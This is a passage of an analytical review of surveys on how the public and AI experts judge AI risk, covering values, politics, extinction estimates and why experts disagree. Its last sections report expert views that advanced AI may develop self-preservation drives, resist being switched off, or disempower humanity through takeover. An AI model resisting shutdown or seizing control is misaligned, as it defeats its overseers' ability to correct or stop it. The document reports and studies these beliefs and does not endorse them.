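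Individualists supported the use of AI more than others, as cultural theory predicts. Egalitarians also tended to support its use and expected more personal benefit from it, although the theory predicts that they would be warier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have thought automated systems would weaken some hierarchies, for example by ignoring a job applicant's background. The finding about egalitarians is evidence against the theory, but it isn't decisive, because the survey asked about benefits and support instead of perceived risk. Egalitarians may also have changed their minds since 2021, as AI companies have become richer and more powerful.

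The researchers repeated part of the analysis with 425 technology workers, most of them computing professionals who had just finished a graduate course in AI. Values were generally related to attitudes in the same direction as among the public. On a five-point scale, the technology workers supported the use of AI 1.17 points more than the public did, but they supported government regulation to the same degree. Their values may explain some of their greater support for AI, since they were less sceptical about technology, but they also differed from the public in age, sex, income and nearly everything else the researchers measured.

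Scepticism about technology predicted opposition to AI, but this explains little, because one of the items measuring scepticism was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and someone who believes this of technology will naturally believe it of AI. Still, the association suggests that many people see AI as one more new technology rather than a special case.

Surveys have found conflicting links between risk aversion and support for AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point of willingness was associated with 0.20 points more agreement that AI should be developed further. People who answered 10 would thus be about two points more supportive than people who answered 0. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead found that risk-averse people were somewhat more supportive of AI.

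Statistical adjustment could produce this conflict, as it did with trust in government. Suppose risk aversion correlates at −0.1 with support for AI and at 0.4 with scepticism about technology, which correlates at −0.5 with support. By the formula above, the coefficient for risk aversion after adjusting for scepticism is (−0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.16), or about +0.12. Cautious people would then be less supportive overall, but more supportive than daring people who are equally sceptical about technology. The two questionnaires may also measure different things, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a scale about risks in everyday life.

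### Do the same values matter everywhere?

Flanders and Nungsari analysed more recent interviews from the World Values Survey, begun in 24 countries in 2024 or 2025. Their main result was that people who are optimistic about science tend to view AI favourably, which agrees with the American finding about scepticism. They also tested how well a machine-learning model could predict a person's view of AI from 287 other questions in the survey. Given one person favourable to AI and one not, the model gave the favourable person the higher score in about 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The question about science optimism was the most useful, but the figure was still about 75% without it because other answers contained much of the same information.

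The link between science optimism and views of AI varied between groups of countries. In a largely secular group that included Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favourably. In a mixed group that included Kenya, Malaysia and Peru, the difference was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, there was no clear link once the researchers allowed for other values. Yet these four countries had the highest average share of favourable views, at 66% of those who gave an opinion. People there evidently have reasons to welcome AI that do not depend on a general faith in science.

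The link between other values and views of AI also seemed to vary by setting. Among secular liberals, a group partly concentrated in Canada and Sweden, people who favoured redistribution were less positive about AI. Cultural theory predicts this, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the opposite for American egalitarians. Secular reasoning was associated with favourable views in one group and, less certainly, with unfavourable views in another.

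These differences are less certain than they look. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into groups in several alternative ways, and only the varying strength of science optimism appeared each time. The national results were also unstable. When they refitted a country's model on different random parts of its data, two lists of the ten best predictors typically shared only about four. But a model trained on 23 countries predicted opinion in the remaining one much less well, ranking the favourable person higher in 65% of pairs on average. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it did so in fewer than 55% of pairs, which is close to guessing. American findings about values may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, though it is not yet known which values matter in which country.

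Values are also a weak predictor of any one person's view of AI. Differences between the 11 value groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in whether people considered AI good or bad.

### Temperament and gender

Personality traits are also somewhat related to fear of AI. Hedrih reports that agreeable people, and those low in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) and loneliness, viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably. Dolan (2026) writes in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* that people who feel in control of their lives and competent with new technology report better experiences with AI.

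Temperament may affect views of regulation differently from views of AI itself. Jovančević and colleagues cite research in which support for strict AI regulation was higher among people who were agreeable, neurotic, or honest and humble. If both results hold, agreeable people are more hopeful about AI and also more in favour of strict rules. They may trust that rules will work, or approve of people behaving considerately. Neurotic people seem to be both more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of rules. A survey that measured only support for regulation would not distinguish between the two groups.

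Women tend to fear advanced AI more than men do. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. Their results imply that a randomly chosen woman would report more fear than a randomly chosen man about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. This difference is modest, and Bullock and colleagues likewise found women only slightly more supportive of slowing or banning AI.

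In Coelho and colleagues' survey of 159 people, more religious participants expected worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21). Political orientation was not significantly related to fear (a correlation of 0.11), but a sample of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.22 or more. The result is compatible with anything from no relation to a moderate one. More than half of the participants leaned left and nearly half were not religious at all, so the survey included relatively few of the people who might differ most.

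### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people think about AI catastrophe with firm expectations of how the world will end. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of such beliefs in 1,409 American adults, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. The study measures five aspects of these beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will, how much personal control one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

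Nearly one in three participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Since these groups held different beliefs about the end of the world, the share in the whole population may differ.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants judged how severe the risk was, how much harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem.

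People who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures, perhaps because human action seems futile or improper if God has decided the outcome. These associations remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

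Expecting the apocalypse doesn't always make people passive. Two Americans may both expect the world to end within 30 years, one because engineers fail to control an AI and the other through divine judgement. The first has a reason to support drastic action against AI, while the second may see no point in it. If pollsters asked only whether AI could end humanity, both might give the same answer.

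People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported extreme measures more, which puzzled the researchers. Some may welcome martial law or other upheaval for its own sake rather than as a way to prevent disaster.

The study is better evidence about attitudes toward global risks in general than about attitudes toward AI. It covered five kinds of risk, so only about 280 people would have considered the technological ones, and AI was just one example of these. The measures in the study were also far more drastic than slowing development. A person could reject martial law as a response to AI and still want companies to stop training larger models.

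### Political parties

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, though the share was 22 points higher among Democrats in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll. If the two groups are equally large, this gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between party and opinion, so party accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion among partisans. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, perceived risk alone accounted for 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI (a correlation of 0.60).

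Beliefs about AI's economic effects may divide the parties more clearly. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They then sorted the respondents into four types using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers.

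At one extreme, people expected AI to help workers, lower prices and improve products. They favoured policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. At the other extreme, people expected companies to use AI to replace workers and harm consumers, and they preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some automated systems. These beliefs aligned closely with people's existing political preferences.

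Borwein and colleagues used answers about AI to form the four types, so disagreement about AI between the types is to be expected. Flanders and Nungsari warn against reading too much into such groups, and when they grouped people by general values alone, the groups hardly differed in their views of AI. The types' alignment with political party is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it.

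Democrats and Republicans can share a worry about AI and still disagree about what to do. Both may think AI is moving too fast, but a Democrat may want limits on automation while a Republican wants fewer data centres near homes, or does not trust the government to set any limits. Politicians who offer rival remedies could then turn the shared worry into a partisan dispute, as Borwein and colleagues expect.

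The political divide may have reversed. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' 2021 survey and slightly more supportive of bans in Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast. The three surveys asked different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, conservatives' personalities and deep values are unlikely to explain it, because they change slowly. A simpler explanation is that many voters follow their leaders, and in 2026 a Republican president was resisting a slowdown. Researchers could test this by surveying the same voters before and after a change of government.

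## How much risk experts see

The typical AI expert thinks that AI will probably cause a major disaster by 2050, but probably will not kill a tenth of humanity this century. These estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. (Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.)

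A major disaster here means an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's estimate was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Both experts and superforecasters saw an even chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. For superforecasters, that implies about a 35% chance by 2035 (0.70 × 0.50), the same probability the public gives for 2050.

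The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
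|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. In the slow scenario, the technology could have reached its limits, or governments could be holding back systems that companies already know how to build, and the first situation may be safer than the second.

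An overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is, so two people who agree on how dangerous AI would be in each one can still differ on the overall risk. If we ignore the scenarios in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2), and someone who gives it a 75% chance should put it at 8%.

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts also worried about what governments might do with AI. Given rapid progress, they saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That is higher than the 10% chance they gave an AI catastrophe by 2100, but the question about democracies counted authoritarianism from any cause.

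"Expert" has a broad meaning on this panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round included 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 industry professionals. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between these groups' beliefs.

### Why a worried public gives the lower estimate

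The public thinks a disaster with 50 deaths is only about half as likely as experts think it is. This seems odd, since most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

Part of the reason may be that the public expects AI to be less capable. In its first results from the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts predict much faster progress than the public does, and an AI system that never becomes very capable has fewer chances to bring down a power grid. People can still worry about such a system, because job losses and fake videos do not require superhuman ability. Neither would count as a disaster in this survey.

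Another possible reason is that people find it hard to add up a risk over many years. If the chance of a disaster is the same every year for the 24.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, the experts' 62% corresponds to about 3.9% a year and the public's 35% to about 1.7%. Both yearly figures sound small. Someone who starts from how likely a disaster seems in the near future, and raises that number only a little because 2050 is far away, will end up too low.

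People may also have overlooked how low the threshold is. Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, but a question about AI killing people may make respondents think of a disaster from a film. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations matters most. Researchers could test the first, that the public's estimate is low because people expect slow progress, by asking the public about the slow and rapid scenarios separately. If that explanation is right, the gap between public and experts should shrink within each scenario.

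### Estimates from people who work on AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who included many leaders in AI safety, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

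People in the AI safety community chose to work on existential risk, mostly because they already thought it was serious. This self-selection can produce a high median risk estimate even if most AI researchers see little danger. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 9 people from the first group and 50 from the second go into safety work, the median estimate in the safety community will be 30%, while the median among all 1,000 researchers is 2%.

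The choice of invitees may have narrowed the range further. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

The 25% figure may still be right. Safety researchers have probably thought about the question for longer than most computer scientists. Selection also works in the other direction, since people who think AI is likely to end in disaster have a reason not to take a job building it.

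The summit's question covered human disempowerment as well as deaths. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count humans as disempowered as long as their considered preferences still shaped the future. A machine takeover that killed no one could count towards the 25%, but not towards the 10% that the institute's experts gave for a catastrophe under rapid progress.

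Forty-three of the 59 attendees also wanted their community to put more effort into preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. The question was about changes to present spending, so this may only mean that they thought human takeover had been neglected.

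A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked several kinds of expert for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the medians as 0.38% for 88 superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk. Because there were only 15 specialists, the 95% confidence interval for their median is wide, from 1.9% to 14%, and their median may not really differ from that of the AI experts. The upper limit of the superforecasters' interval was 0.75%.

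Superforecasters had a better forecasting record, but they may have underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the same tournament, they gave a 1% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, while experts gave 9%. It also found that AI had advanced faster on benchmarks than participants expected.

The gap is widest when researchers choose participants for their views. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A journalist could quote either figure as the view of people who had studied the matter.

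### Four questions about extinction

The best-known estimate from AI researchers is a 5% chance of human extinction. It comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. They all answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be. The term means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

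| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The 10% looks illogical. Extinction through loss of control of AI is only one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the question about control should get a lower answer than the broader question. One explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine, which leads people to judge the specific story as more likely than the general event that includes it.

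But the answers to the two questions differ much less than their medians do. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. The share who said 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the question about control. With 1,321 people answering the broad question and 661 the one about control, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance.

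The researchers' estimates also varied widely around the 5% median. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, because some researchers gave very high numbers. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Few of the experts surveyed wanted a drastic change of pace. AI Impacts asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally, so that rivals would not pull ahead. Even then, slightly more chose faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), while 27% chose the current speed.

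### Tasks and occupations

The wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform humans. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, which it defined in nearly the same words. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

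An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap between the forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations. They note that the question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

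Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Some respondents received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years until AI would reach the milestone. Others received a number of years, such as 20, and estimated the probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second, although both figures appear to describe when experts expect the same event.

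These forecasts are now three years old, and comparisons with newer ones have to account for differences in definition and sample. At the 2026 summit, the median date for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 was 2033. That milestone is easier to reach than automating every job, and the forecasts came from the same 59 people who had chosen to work on existential risk.

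### Does the question presuppose the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who already see AI as an existential threat. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

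The survey's results answer part of this objection. Respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist only in the question about long-run effects. The three extinction questions referred to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer 0%. If the assumption had inflated the answers, the question that contained it should have had the highest share of people answering 10% or more, but it had the lowest.

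Dietterich's broader point still holds, because merely asking about a possibility can make it seem worth taking seriously, and all four of AI Impacts' versions mention extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But specifying a mechanism might have raised the estimates, as the answers to the question about losing control suggest.

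Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that people have often said nobody working in AI worries about this risk. Even an unreliable guess of 5% from thousands of researchers refutes that claim.

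AI Impacts also argues that the result did not arise because worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

That last finding is good evidence against selection bias, but it also weakens the 5% as an expert judgement, because some of these people could not remember ever having thought about the subject. They may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

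Another experiment shows that such estimates can depend so heavily on how the question is asked that they mean little. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave human extinction a median probability of 5% when they answered in percentages. When the question first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

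AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveyed were confused in this way. Someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Also, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas more thought should make a misunderstanding less likely. These arguments are reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tested them by giving its own respondents the version with lightning.

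### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They asked an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with some answers placed in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

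Karanam, a member of the team, gave the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The survey question does not support that reading, because it records only each person's greatest worry. If 34% of researchers were seriously worried about extinction, but nine in ten of those were even more worried about something else, the result would be the same 3.4%.

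Misinformation shows how large this effect can be. The same survey also let researchers tick any number of harms from a list, and 77% ticked misinformation and fake news (Tech Brew, 2025), though few name it as their greatest worry.

| Type of question | Misinformation | AI out of control or causing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Name the one thing that worries you most (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 8.8% | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
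| Tick every harm you expect (Tech Brew) | 77% | – |
| Rate how much concern each scenario deserves (Grace and colleagues) | 86% substantial or extreme | more than 30% substantial or extreme |

The share for each concern also depends on how broadly its category was defined. Besides existential risk, O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together the four make up at most 10.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one. That is about the same as malicious use, the largest category. Fears about who holds power through AI were similarly split among concentration of power (3.9%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and technology companies (2.1%). Hardly anyone (0.2%) named international competition or conflict, although it features heavily in political arguments for developing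 AI quickly.

Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and diversity among researchers. AI Impacts says that its own survey had a response rate of 15% and the London survey only 4%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for theirs. Both figures for the London survey are correct, because the team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) ended up in the final data. The 7.6% is the better comparison with AI Impacts' 15%, which counts everyone who entered any answer.

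The two results are compatible because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Neither survey measures how worried researchers are about extinction. AI Impacts collected estimates from people whether or not they had a view, and the London team counted worry about extinction only when it came first. A better survey would ask researchers how likely they think extinction is, how worried they are about it and whether they had considered it before, and would not raise the subject in its opening questions.

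The London survey also shows why fear of AI and a wish for slower development need not go together among experts, since believing that AGI is coming gives people reason both to fear it and to want it. In the survey, 51% of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The researchers with these worries and those who wanted rapid development may be different people within the group.

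### Experts and the public

Experts and the public differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts who had written papers or given talks for AI conferences (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Share of each group | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
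| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Expect fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

McClain and colleagues' experts were much less worried than the public about jobs, but the two groups had nearly the same views on misinformation, bias and regulation. Most of the experts did not oppose regulation, even though they were more positive about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared researchers with the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as harms, but 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared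 with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

Some of the experts' optimism reflects the high proportion of men among them. Among McClain and colleagues' experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be about 50%, and the gap with the public would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 33. Views also differed by employer. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

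Famous people in AI may also focus on different issues from the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential figures emphasised regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that these figures talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money. Their data can't establish that, because they collected the public's views on a website built for the purpose but took the influential figures' views from magazine interviews about each person's work. A regulator, for example, may have talked about regulation only because the interviewer asked about their job.

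The largest gap in expectations is between the public and the staff of an AI company. In August 2026, Anthropic asked American adults and its own employees mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then.

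The 39% leaves out people who answered "don't know". They made up 12% to 21% of the public, depending on the question, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Including them would lower the share to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the polling firm repeated the survey with other Americans in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, so opinion may be changing quickly.

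The 91% figure for Anthropic's employees is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. Although these employees work with advanced AI every day and may know better than the public what it can do, they also chose to join a company whose success depends on AI becoming very capable, and the survey covered every department, not only researchers.

Among both workers and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues' results suggest that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do rather than about what would follow for workers. An American who came to share the staff's view of AI's abilities might become gloomier about jobs. McClain and colleagues' experts were less worried about jobs than the public was, but they answered two years earlier,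 before AI could do many of the things that Anthropic's staff had seen it do.

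## Why experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures and reports a survey of 111 AI experts about the beliefs that go with worry or doubt about this risk. Two other teams have looked for the source of the disagreement, one by analyzing the arguments that podcast guests made about AI and the other by having forecasters with opposing views debate each other for two months.

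### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated nine statements, which Field had based on objections that AI experts raised in earlier interviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", so this question measured the pace they preferred.

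The ratings formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, tended to think that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

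These beliefs varied with how soon respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. The difference is larger than the standard deviation of 1.32 across all respondents. But 3.4 is only a little above the midpoint, so even the people who wanted AGI soon were not very confident that AI could be turned off. Some may expect the benefits to be worth the risk.

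The clusters are groups of statements, so they don't show that experts fall into two camps. The same correlations could appear if experts ranged along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most near the middle. The average rating for "future AIs will be tools" was in fact 3.06. Some correlations also follow from the meaning of the words, since a system without drives of its own cannot have a drive for self-preservation.

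Field also compared experts by type of work:

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
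| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by 0.36 points on whether AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, by 0.52 points on whether it will be a tool, and by 1.64 points on whether humans could switch it off. They seem to disagree more about whether humans could still stop AI than about whether it will have goals. An academic may well expect a system to resist being switched off but also expect engineers to succeed in switching it off.

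The averages for safety researchers are less reliable than those for academics. They are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests they come from seven people. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 about the off switch, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers also came from the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field carried out the study.

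A person can think a risk is exaggerated and still take it seriously. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100).

### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing AI safety research than from rejecting its premises. Survey respondents reported how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The better they knew this term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

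At least 37% of Field's respondents had heard of the term, although the abstract says that only 21% had. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew it a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

The correlation for this term was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated, though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong. Only 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected AI to remain a tool, compared with 41% of the others, but in a sample of this size that difference could be due to chance.

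The safety researchers alone could account for much of the −0.23 correlation between familiarity and the view that the risks are overstated. They made up about 9% of the respondents who gave their occupation, and scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower than the others on that view. If they also scored 1.8 standard deviations higher on familiarity, the correlation in the whole sample would be about −0.21 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.8 × −1.4), even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

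Causation may also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think AGI is far away. And even if reading the literature does make people worry, the worry could still be mistaken. People who know a lot of astrological terms, for example, are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology.

In the same survey, Field tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology: an essay by Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was a neutral comparison. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the four texts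 had similar effects. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing.

Field reads this as support for stable worldviews that resist new arguments, but the experiment is too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. Because everyone was asked twice, the study may have been able to detect smaller changes. If people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.53 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on the five-point scale for whether the risks are overstated. Few people change their minds that much after reading for five minutes. The sceptics may have been unpersuadable, or each text may have moved them a little, and the results are consistent with both.

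### Sorting the premises of an argument

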